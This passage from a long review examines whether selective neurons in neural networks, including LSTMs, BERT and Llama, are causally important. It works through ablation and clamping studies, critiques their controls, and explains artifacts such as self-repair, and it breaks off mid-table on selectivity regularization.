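A closely related case comes from another LSTM, in which researchers removed each unit in turn to see which ones were necessary. Most later work of this kind is on transformers. Some teams chose neurons by what activates them, while others chose them by their effect on the output or by their weights.

### Two number units in an LSTM

An English verb has to agree with its subject even when other words come between them, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an existing LSTM handles this agreement. The network has 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They held each unit at zero, one at a time, and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher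 probability than the wrong one. They tested 600 examples of each kind of sentence.

Two units had exceptional effects. Removing unit 988 mattered only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 mattered only when it was plural. These are the results for sentences with one noun between subject and verb:

| Example | Intact network | Unit 988 removed | Unit 776 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
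| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | drop under 10 points | drop under 10 points |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | drop under 10 points |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | drop under 10 points | 78.3% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | drop under 10 points | 48.0% |

Without the relevant unit, the network does no better than chance (50%) when the two nouns differ in number. No other unit consistently had this effect. The two largest drops in the table, 33 and 44 percentage points, are unlikely to be due to luck, even with 1,300 units tested, because the standard error with 600 sentences is about 2 points. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their key findings in copies of the network trained from different random starting weights.

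These units were found by the damage their removal caused, so their selectivity had to be shown separately. Their activity supports it, since each unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural when the subject appears and keeps that information while the network reads the second noun. Each unit's output weights also push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit reduced it by less than 10 points. The singular unit would have been easy to miss with this test alone, because an average over many kinds of sentence can hide a large effect on one kind, as overall accuracy can with damage to one class of image.

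In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit had little effect on performance. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that encode the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is enough when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Removing all ten reduced performance on simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The network therefore relies on a group of units for simple sentences and on one unit for each of the hard cases.

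### Syntax units chosen by their activity

The network must also track the structure of the sentence to keep the subject's number for the right length of time. To find units that do this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict, from the network's activity, how many phrases are still open at each word. They then picked out the units with exceptionally large weights. They chose these units based only on activity, so removing them could test whether selectivity predicts importance.

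Removing the syntax units together reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. In a comparison with 1,000 random sets of the same size, the probability of a random set doing as much damage was below 0.001 for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, the result was marginally significant (*p* = 0.052).

One of them, unit 1150, becomes more active between the subject and its verb, and its activity drops sharply after the verb. Its exceptionally strong connections to both number units push the weight on their old value towards 1 and the weight on new input towards 0. This suggests that while unit 1150 is active, the number units keep their stored value and new nouns don't change it.

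This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from weights and recorded activity. Forcing unit 1150 to a low value mid-sentence would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the number units should then lose the subject's number or replace it with the next noun's.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim about causally important neurons in transformers concerns facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and searched its 12 feed-forward layers, which have 3,072 neurons each, for neurons that raise the probability of the correct answer.

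Their attribution score adds up the effect on that probability as a neuron's activity rises from zero to its natural value *w*, with everything else in the layer left alone:

score = *w* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*w*) dα = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0)

Here *P* is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activity, and *P*′ is its slope. The second half of the equation shows that the integral equals the drop in this probability when the neuron is ablated, or set to zero. If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the integral is 0.10. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps, so their score is almost exactly this drop.

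"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified about four neurons per fact by keeping those that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. The score already measures the effect of zeroing a neuron, so a large drop is unsurprising.

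As a comparison, Dai and colleagues chose neurons by their activity alone. Zeroing those reduced the probability by only 1.47%. This looks like strong evidence that activity is a poor guide to importance, but the comparison neurons were not selective. They were simply the most active, and they were active on everything:

| Average activity on | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activity |
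|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention both parts of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Texts that mention only its subject | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The first column is more useful for the dispute over selectivity. Neurons chosen for their effect on a fact were active mainly on texts that express it, and these texts came from a web search that played no part in choosing the neurons. The important neurons were therefore selective in this case. Testing whether selective neurons are also important would require ranking neurons by the difference between the first row and the other two, then removing the highest-ranked ones.

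Dai and colleagues also tested how specific the neurons are. For each of four relations, such as place of birth, they removed the 20 neurons identified most often across its facts and measured perplexity, which rises when the model gives correct answers a lower probability. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% for the targeted relation and by 1% to 10% for other relations. This is good evidence of specialization, though the paper doesn't report removing random neurons for comparison in this test.

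In the other test, they rewrote the output weights of about four neurons to replace one answer with another, such as one city with a different one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. The random neurons are a weak control because most were probably inactive on the prompt, and an inactive neuron contributes nothing regardless of its output weights. Rewriting equally active but unselective neurons would have been a stronger control.

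### The critique of knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons that affect whether BERT predicts a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those") before a noun. They found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun.

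Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words not included in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", and to "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that such neurons reflect which words occur together, rather than a grammatical rule or a piece of knowledge.

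They also object that the effects are too small. Across four sets of sentences, suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

This is compatible with the large changes in probability that Dai and colleagues found. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and the next best has 0.10. A 29% reduction lowers the correct answer's probability to about 0.43, and the model still gives the same answer. So a neuron can have a specific effect on every prompt without changing the answer on most of them.

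The grammatical test was also easy, because the determiner and the noun were adjacent. The LSTM's number units had little effect on similarly easy sentences, where other units carried the same information. Niu and colleagues found no unit as decisive as unit 776, but their test was unlikely to reveal one even if it existed.

The critique is convincing against the claim that a few neurons store a fact, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that individual neurons have specific effects. Removing the plural neuron, for example, changes the probabilities of a recognizable group of words in the expected direction.

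### Neurons for particular languages

Multilingual models provide a more direct test because researchers have chosen neurons only by which language activates them. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how often each neuron was active in each language and selected those with low entropy across languages, meaning they were active mainly in one or two. When they switched off the neurons for a language, the model became much worse at understanding and producing that language. Lee and colleagues later used the same kind of measure to find emotion neurons.

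This is evidence for selectivity because the neurons were chosen without using information about their effects. But the evidence concerns groups of neurons, and the groups overlap. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports that language-specific neurons in two models, Mistral and Vicuna, overlap more between related languages. A neuron on the Spanish list may therefore also be on the French list, and removing the Spanish group could impair the model in both languages. The same study found a notable absence of language-specific neurons in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, so their presence may depend on how a model was trained.

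Neurons whose removal damages a model also aren't necessarily useful for improving it. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) concludes that using language-specific neurons doesn't help transfer abilities from one language to another.

### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas with a "localizer", a standard comparison of brain activity under different conditions. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied such a comparison to language models and then ablated the units it identified. This significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

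As with the language-specific neurons, researchers identified these units from their activity and tested them by removing them. The result therefore supports a link between selectivity and importance for broad functions such as language. Because the researchers removed the units as a group, we can't tell from this result what role any single unit plays.

The later study extends the method to reasoning about other people's beliefs and to mathematics, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compares the localized units with random units and with the units least active during the task. Both controls are useful, but neither separates the effect of a unit's selectivity from the effect of its activity level. Zeroing the least active units may have little effect on behavior simply because it barely changes their activity. A stricter control would use units that are as active as the localized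 ones but respond equally in both conditions.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses these methods to compare types of grammatical agreement, and finds that large language models use the same units for several of them. If so, a unit that affects subject–verb agreement may not be specific to verbs, and testing it on only that type would give a misleading idea of its role.

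*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a particularly clear contrast with random neurons. In Llama-3, it measured how often ablation changed a word's part of speech:

| Part of speech | Random neurons ablated | Key neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 4.1% | 59.2% |
| Verbs | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverbs | 0.85% | 37% |
| Nouns | 4.9% | 22.3% |

Ablating an equal number of typical neurons would cause far too little general damage to explain the differences. But ablating more active neurons might cause more, so it would help to know whether ablating the verb neurons also affected nouns and adjectives. If each group has a specific role, ablating it should mainly affect its own part of speech.

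### Clamping "dog" and "California" neurons

A recent experiment similar to the clamping of the sentiment unit used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward layers. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) looked for neurons in this model tied to single words, and chose them without running any text through it. He converted each neuron's input weights into word probabilities using the model's final layer, which normally turns internal activity into a prediction. If a neuron's weights gave "dog" an unusually high probability, he labeled it the "dog" neuron.

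Davies then gave the model the prompt "My favourite animal is" and held the neuron at values from −500 to 500. At strongly negative values the probability of "dog" fell to zero, and at strongly positive values it rose above 0.9. He also clamped the neuron at 145 in a version of the model trained to hold conversations, and asked the model about its favourite animal. He reports that it always answered with dogs. Of the five printed answers from the unaltered model, only one names dogs as the favourite.

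The "California" neuron also had a strong effect, but in an unexpected direction. When Davies clamped it at a large negative value, the probability of "California" after the prompt "I live in" rose to nearly 1.

The structure of Llama's feed-forward layers can explain this. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce a gate value *g* and a second value *u*. The neuron's activity is

SiLU(*g*) × *u*

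where SiLU is a smooth function that can be slightly negative. Davies clamped *u*. If SiLU(*g*) is −0.1 and he sets *u* to −500, the activity is +50, while setting *u* to +500 makes it −50. Another possibility is that the neuron's output weights reduce the probability of "California" when its activity is positive. In either case, the input weights that Davies used to find the neuron don't determine the direction of its effect.

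These results show that one neuron can be enough to control a model's answer to a suitable prompt. They are weaker evidence of selectivity, because Davies didn't measure which texts activate the neurons. He also doesn't report clamping other neurons to the same values as a control, or comparing those values with the chosen neurons' normal range. A random neuron is unlikely to make a model talk about dogs, but one tied to "puppy" or "pet" might, so testing such neurons would show how unusual the chosen neuron is.

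Not every concept has its own neuron. When Davies searched for "Dumbledore", he found a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards in general. Sherlock Holmes, however, had a dominant neuron. Davies suggests this is because the model had seen more text about Holmes, though he did not test this.

### Neurons that respond to literary prose

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, reports that selective neurons can harm the behavior they seem to represent. He compared GPT-2 Medium's activity on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activity on an imitation written by GPT-4. He ranked the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers by how much their activity differed between the two texts, relative to its normal variation. Most of the top neurons were more active on Melville's text.

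Enkhbayar then set neurons to zero while the model continued opening lines from the story. Removing the single top neurons had mixed effects. Four of ten removals lowered a score for literary style, but the average effect was a gain of 8.8%. He also removed growing sets of neurons from one layer:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
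| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better |

Removing 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to good prose may interfere with writing it. If so, they would be an example of selective units that harm a network's performance, which Morcos and colleagues had suggested was possible.

The evidence for it is weak. The score combines the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas, so a rambling sentence of short words would score well. No human judged the texts. The model wrote only 250 tokens for each of three prompts, choosing words partly at random. The study does not report removing random neurons for comparison. The values in the early rows of the table also rise and fall in a way that looks like noise.

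Another test in the same study gave conflicting evidence. Removing neurons from several layers made the score worse in every case, by as much as 20.7% for four layers. In this test, even removing them from the original layer alone lowered the score by 3.4%.

Amplifying neurons that prefer Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. Removing selective neurons and amplifying them therefore both moved these measures in the "literary" direction. The two experiments did not use exactly the same sets of neurons, but a simple explanation is that many kinds of disturbance have this effect, which ablating random neurons would have tested.

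Some of the reported figures also conflict. The largest difference between Melville and the imitation is 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in the tables. The neuron whose removal did the most harm is supposedly among the top ten, but it is missing from the table of the top 20. The study reports splitting a 14,000-word story into 156 overlapping chunks. That would require about 60,000 tokens, or more than four per word, although English words normally need fewer than two.

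This study doesn't establish that removing literary neurons improves prose, though the idea remains plausible. A neuron that is active when a model processes a certain kind of text doesn't necessarily help it generate that kind of text, and only an intervention during generation can show whether it does.

### How few neurons carry a behavior

Many researchers have assumed that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying a transformer. Feldhus and Kopf (2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*) explain that a neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, which is called polysemanticity. They cite an attempt to automatically describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which produced only about 1,000 descriptions (0.3%) that let another model predict the neuron's activity well.

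Sparse autoencoders, which Surkov and colleagues used on an image generator, are meant to address this problem. If a behavior depends on many neurons but only a few of their learned features, the features should be better for explaining and controlling the model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B. In a task similar to the one for the LSTM, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how much more strongly it predicted "have" than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference and kept the highest-ranked neurons as a "circuit".

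They evaluated each circuit in two ways, holding ablated neurons at their average activity. Let *m* be the model's average preference for the correct verb. Then

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* intact − *m* with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. The second measure, completeness, is calculated the same way, except that the first term is the preference with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with nothing, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without it. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the behavior by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the behavior disappears without it.

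About 200 neurons, out of almost 460,000 in the model, were enough for nearly perfect scores. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. They chose neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, so lucky choices did not inflate the result. Circuits made of learned features were about the same size. An older way of estimating contributions had made neurons look somewhat worse than features, but a better method removed the difference. Two of Google's Gemma-2 models gave similar results in comparisons that used the older method.

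Another comparison, similar to the random-rotation control for image classifiers, used circuits made of a feed-forward layer's outputs, which researchers had used previously. Each output is a mixture of neurons, combined by the layer's final weights. These circuits had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. This suggests that individual neurons are special compared with arbitrary combinations, though the mixtures were set by the model's learned weights and were not random.

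These circuits show that a transformer's behavior on a narrow task can depend on a tiny share of its neurons, so single neurons could have large effects. They don't show that selectivity predicts importance, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by their contribution to the output.

Arora and colleagues found such a neuron in a second task, which used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. For this example, they traced 257 important neurons and sorted the 23 they picked out with meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group was the only intervention that left the top answer unchanged.

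They then varied a single neuron that, according to its automatic description, responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activity to between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The description was based on the neuron's activity, and it fits this effect well.

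This test is the best evidence in a recent transformer that one recognizable neuron can determine an answer. Arora and colleagues do not describe a comparison with other neurons, but a general disturbance would probably not replace so many capitals with the correct states. A more serious limitation is that they identified the neuron by its importance on the same kind of question.

### Neurons and learned features as controls

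Unlike learned features, neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find them. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces a layer's activity only approximately, and the part it misses can affect the model's behavior without belonging to any feature. Feldhus and Kopf also note that autoencoders have done worse than simple linear classifiers in some tests.

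The evidence is less complete on control than on circuit size. In image generation, Surkov and colleagues found that learned features changed pictures more precisely than neurons did. Arora and colleagues steered neurons in a language model but did not steer learned features on the same questions. Their finding that neuron and feature circuits were equal in size therefore doesn't show which of the two gives cleaner control.

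Side effects are the main uncertainty. The test with the capital neuron tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. If the neuron is also active on unrelated text, turning it down everywhere could change other answers. A fair comparison would adjust one neuron and one learned feature until they had the same effect on the capitals, then measure how much each changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

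## Why both sets of results can be true

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much damage its removal does. In other experiments, removing selective units or forcing them to activate affected one class, object or word and left most others unchanged. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2018 that these findings are compatible, and later work has added more reasons to think so. Each reason explains only some of the results.

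### Averaging over classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a large loss on one class can barely change it. Removing AlexNet's bed unit lowered accuracy over 365 classes by 0.2 points, which is a net loss of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points summed over the classes. Youth hostels lost 23 points and bedrooms 15, for a total of 38. The other 363 classes lost a net 35 points, an average of about 0.1 point each.

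Zhou and colleagues rounded the two accuracies (50.6% and 50.4%), so the true drop could be between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and the total between about 37 and 110. Even at the top of that range, the other classes lost an average of only 0.2 points each.

Removing a different, hypothetical unit might lower accuracy by 0.5 points on every class. Overall accuracy would then also fall by 0.5 points, two and a half times as much as when the bed unit is removed. But removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, while no class would lose more than 0.5 points without the hypothetical unit.

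Gains in other classes can make a loss even harder to see in overall accuracy. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on its own class by 20 points but raises it on the other 364 classes by an average of 0.05 points, the gains add up to 18.2 points. Overall accuracy then falls by 1.8/365, or about 0.005 points. Kanda and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they deleted units from two ImageNet classifiers.

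Averaging explains most of the apparent conflict between Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing more selective units did less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class, so both results held for the same removals. Averaging also fits the LSTM result, where removing the singular unit lowered performance by 33 points on one kind of sentence but by less than 10 on a mixture of sentences. The image-generator studies avoided the problem by counting tree pixels instead of all altered pixels. If trees cover 12% of the average church picture, removing 53.3% of the tree pixels changes only about 6% of the picture.

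Averaging explains less when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 20-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, compared with 0.02 points on ImageNet. But Morcos and colleagues found their strongest negative correlation, −0.428, on CIFAR-10, so something other than averaging must account for much of that result.

### Weak correlations and strong effects

A correlation near zero over all units is compatible with a very strong effect of one selective unit. Consider five units:

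| Unit | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.9 | 10 |

The most selective of the five units does at least 25 times as much damage as any other, but the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is exactly zero, because among the other four units, damage falls as selectivity rises. A Pearson correlation, which takes the amount of damage into account, would be about 0.69.

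Morcos and colleagues claim only that class selectivity is not a good predictor of which units matter more. They write in an appendix that their results don't rule out the existence of such units, or other ways of predicting which ones they are. Many of the experiments on the other side support claims about particular units, such as the LSTM's plural unit or the StyleGAN2 channel for grey hair. Those claims can be true of a network in which class selectivity is a poor predictor.

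*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) contains both sets of results. The researchers asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The researchers replaced a neuron's activity on one statement with its activity on the other, then measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 52.7% of that preference. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57%.

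Ahmad and colleagues first found these neurons through their selectivity, because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply. They then found the same neurons in a longer list of neurons and other directions, which they compiled by searching the models' weights for ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Many others on the list had no effect on the verdict or pushed slightly against it. A search for "truth neurons" on this list would find one or two decisive ones, but the correlation between selectivity and causal effect across the whole list could easily be weak.

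The figure of about half overstates the effect of removal alone, because swapping in the partner's activity removes the signal for "true" and also supplies the signal for "false". If the model's preference changes in proportion to the signal, removing the signal without reversing it would give a figure of about a quarter.

### Units chosen for their effects

When experimenters choose units because removing them does a lot of damage, and then find that those units are selective, they show that important units tend to be selective, but not that selective units tend to be important.

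The difference is greatest in late layers, where most units are selective. Suppose a layer has 500 units, of which 450 are highly selective and 10 are important, meaning that removing any one of them does serious damage. If 9 of those 10 are selective, then 90% of the important units are selective. But only 2% of the selective units are important (9 of 450), the same share as among the unselective units (1 of 50). Selectivity therefore doesn't help identify the important units in this layer.

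Many of the most striking results came from looking first for units that affect the network's behavior. Examples include the ski resort units in VGG-16, the number units in the LSTM, BERT's knowledge neurons and the neuron for state capitals in Llama. These findings are compatible with the 2018 result, however large the effects are.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to units that experimenters chose by what activates them, such as the face, body, scene and word units in AlexNet, the tree units with the highest IoU scores, the language-specific neurons and the sentiment unit. These units did have the effects their selectivity suggested. But most of these cases involve groups of units, and the selectivity is usually for something other than an output class.

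### Redundancy and compensation

Removing one component can be harmless if others perform the same function. Later layers can also compensate for part of the loss. Both effects make the removed component look less important than it is.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its original output adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer and how far that score fell after the ablation.

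For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the leading answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the fall to be at least that large, because later layers also lose whatever they were getting from the ablated layer. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so an attention layer that directly adds 10 to the score would appear to add only about 3 when ablated.

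Dropout does not explain this result, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues themselves connect their finding to the 2018 study. They warn that the damage from an ablation can be misleading unless one also looks at how later parts of the network change, and suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models also compensate for the loss of smaller components. They ablated single attention heads, several of which make up an attention layer, on ordinary text from the models' training data. Later parts of the models often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect was not clearly related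 to the damage from removing the head.

Some of this compensation needs no backup component. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides its internal activity by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the division leaves the remaining activity slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Without the head the score would be 14.5, but if the division amplifies everything by 2%, the score is 14.79, and the loss appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation they measured.

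Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that components step in after a removal. They argue that the later components were already working against the removed one, and that removing it simply leaves them with less to oppose. An example shows why one ablation can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the correct answer's score:

| | Intact | Neuron's signal halved | Neuron's signal removed |
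|---|---|---|---|
| A later neuron always subtracts 40% of the signal | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| A backup adds 4, but only when the signal is gone | 10 | 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Removing the signal lowers the score by 6 in both cases. Halving it lowers the score by 3 in the first row and by 5 in the second, so testing intermediate strengths can distinguish the accounts. Ahmad and colleagues tested several strengths, and the later neurons and directions mostly responded in proportion to the change in the signal, as in the first row. Of the 81 they tested downstream of the main neurons, 52 counteracted the signal, 16 passed it on, and 13 showed no reliable response. The amplifying division explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. These figures come from one true/false task, and the researchers chose the 81 for their connection with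 words for truth. But the pattern also appeared when GPT-2 Small had to identify a sentence's indirect object. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect in that task responded in proportion, and all seven counteracted the signal.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the damage from ablating a neuron correctly measures what the network loses but understates what the neuron contributed. In the first row of the table, the neuron contributes 10 but the network loses only 6.

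Redundancy and compensation help to explain harmless removals, such as the deletion of the happiness neurons from Llama. They explain a weak correlation less well, because they can weaken a rank correlation only if they affect some units more than others. Hiding 70% of every unit's importance, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. Compensation would be uneven if McGrath and colleagues' suggestion about important components is right, and Rushing and Nanda did find it to be uneven, but both studies concern attention in language models. Nobody has shown that highly selective units in image classifiers get more compensation than other units. The amplifying division probably played no part in the 2018 convolutional networks, because batch normalization normally uses fixed averages at test time and so wouldn't respond to a removal.

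There is evidence of redundancy between larger parts of image classifiers. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested classifiers that combine attention with another kind of layer, called Mamba. Removing a single attention or Mamba block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 points, depending on the model. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from single removals. Disturbances of the same size that did not match the blocks' content compounded much less, so most of the extra loss came from the content the blocks carried jointly.

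*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find backups by looking for components whose removal does more damage once certain others have been removed. The same search would be useful in an image classifier. One could remove a selective unit that had seemed unimportant and check whether other units that respond to the same thing become more important.

### What setting a unit to zero does

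Redundancy makes units look less important than they are. Setting a unit to zero can have the opposite effect, because later layers may then receive a combination of activities unlike any in training.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a useful scale for this problem. Take a neuron's activity *a* on one input and the midpoint *m* between that activity and its activity on an input of the opposite kind. If an experimenter sets the neuron to *v*, the "dose" is

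dose = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 makes its value the same for both kinds of input, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it would normally have for the other kind.

Suppose a bed unit has an activity of 4 on a bedroom and 0 on a kitchen, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the unit to zero on the bedroom gives a dose of (0 − 2) / (4 − 2) = −1. Later layers then receive the same signal from this unit as they would if there were no bed. Setting the unit to zero on the kitchen changes nothing. Some of the 23-point loss on youth hostels could therefore come from misleading evidence as well as missing evidence.

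Setting a unit to zero can be a more extreme change if the unit is never near zero. For example, if a unit's activity is 5 on one kind of input and 3 on the other, setting it to zero on the first gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4, far outside its normal range. Most of the image classifiers here use ReLU units, which are often at zero, so such extreme doses should be less common in them.

Kousar and Zia measured how much damage comes from the size of a disturbance alone. They ablated a block by replacing its output with its average, recorded the change in each channel, and then, as a control, applied the same changes to the wrong channels. If the ablation changes three channels by −3, 0 and +1, the control might change them by 0, +1 and −3. Both disturbances have the same overall size and enter the network at the same point, but only the ablation removes what the block computed.

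In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and scrambled ablations reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the difference, averaged over the blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 points. An experimenter who looked only at the real ablations would have mistaken sensitivity to any disturbance for evidence about the blocks' content. The same test did detect content in other classifiers. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled ones.

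Setting components to zero can also hide damage. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head in a small language model, the model's overall activity shrank on every word they examined, so the final division amplified the remaining scores. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text had the same effect on 91% of the words. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though that head had been supporting the word.

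These distortions can't explain why the two 2018 studies reached different conclusions, because Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both set units to zero. They affect how much of each reported loss we should attribute to a unit's normal role. But a general disturbance is unlikely to impair recognition mainly of youth hostels and bedrooms, or to remove trees from a picture while leaving the church intact. The risk of distortion is greater in experiments such as the one that held the "dog" neuron at values as extreme as ±500 without checking its normal range.

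### Selectivity for classes or for concepts

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for output classes, but most units with well-known effects are selective for concepts, such as beds, trees, sentiment or grammatical number. The class selectivity index can rank such a unit below one that has little effect on the network's behavior.

Suppose one unit responds to an object that appears in 100 of 365 scene classes. Its average activity is 6 on those classes and 0 on the rest, so its class selectivity index is about 0.57. Another unit has an average activity of 0.1 on one class and 0 on the others, so its index is 1. Removing the first unit could affect 100 classes, while removing the second takes away a very weak signal from one. Enough units like these would produce a negative correlation between class selectivity and overall damage. This may partly explain the negative correlations in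 early layers, where units tend to respond to simple features that many classes share.

This explanation covers the generator and language-model results particularly well, since those networks don't sort their inputs into classes. It also fits Ukita's finding that removing units selective for the orientation of edges is especially damaging. But the 2018 result can still appear when selectivity is measured for concepts. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing the units that best matched a concept tended to do less overall damage than removing other units. Those units were important for particular classes, so the damage still has to be measured for each class separately.

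Comparisons of whole networks also provide some evidence. Bau and colleagues (2017) found that networks with more concept-selective units were better at recognizing human actions. Morcos and colleagues replied that this could be a side effect of size. A network with more units will have more concept-selective ones if the proportion stays the same, and deeper networks also have more of them. The comparison therefore can't show that the concept-selective units caused the better performance.

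### Training networks to be less selective

The most serious challenge to the importance of selective units doesn't depend on ablation. Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers while directly discouraging class selectivity. Training normally minimizes a loss that measures classification errors. They changed it to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalizes selectivity. With α = −1, an average index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes the network to classify well with less selective units. Twenty copies of each network were trained for each setting. The penalty was applied to every convolutional layer but not to the output layer, which has to be selective for classes.

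| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | none |
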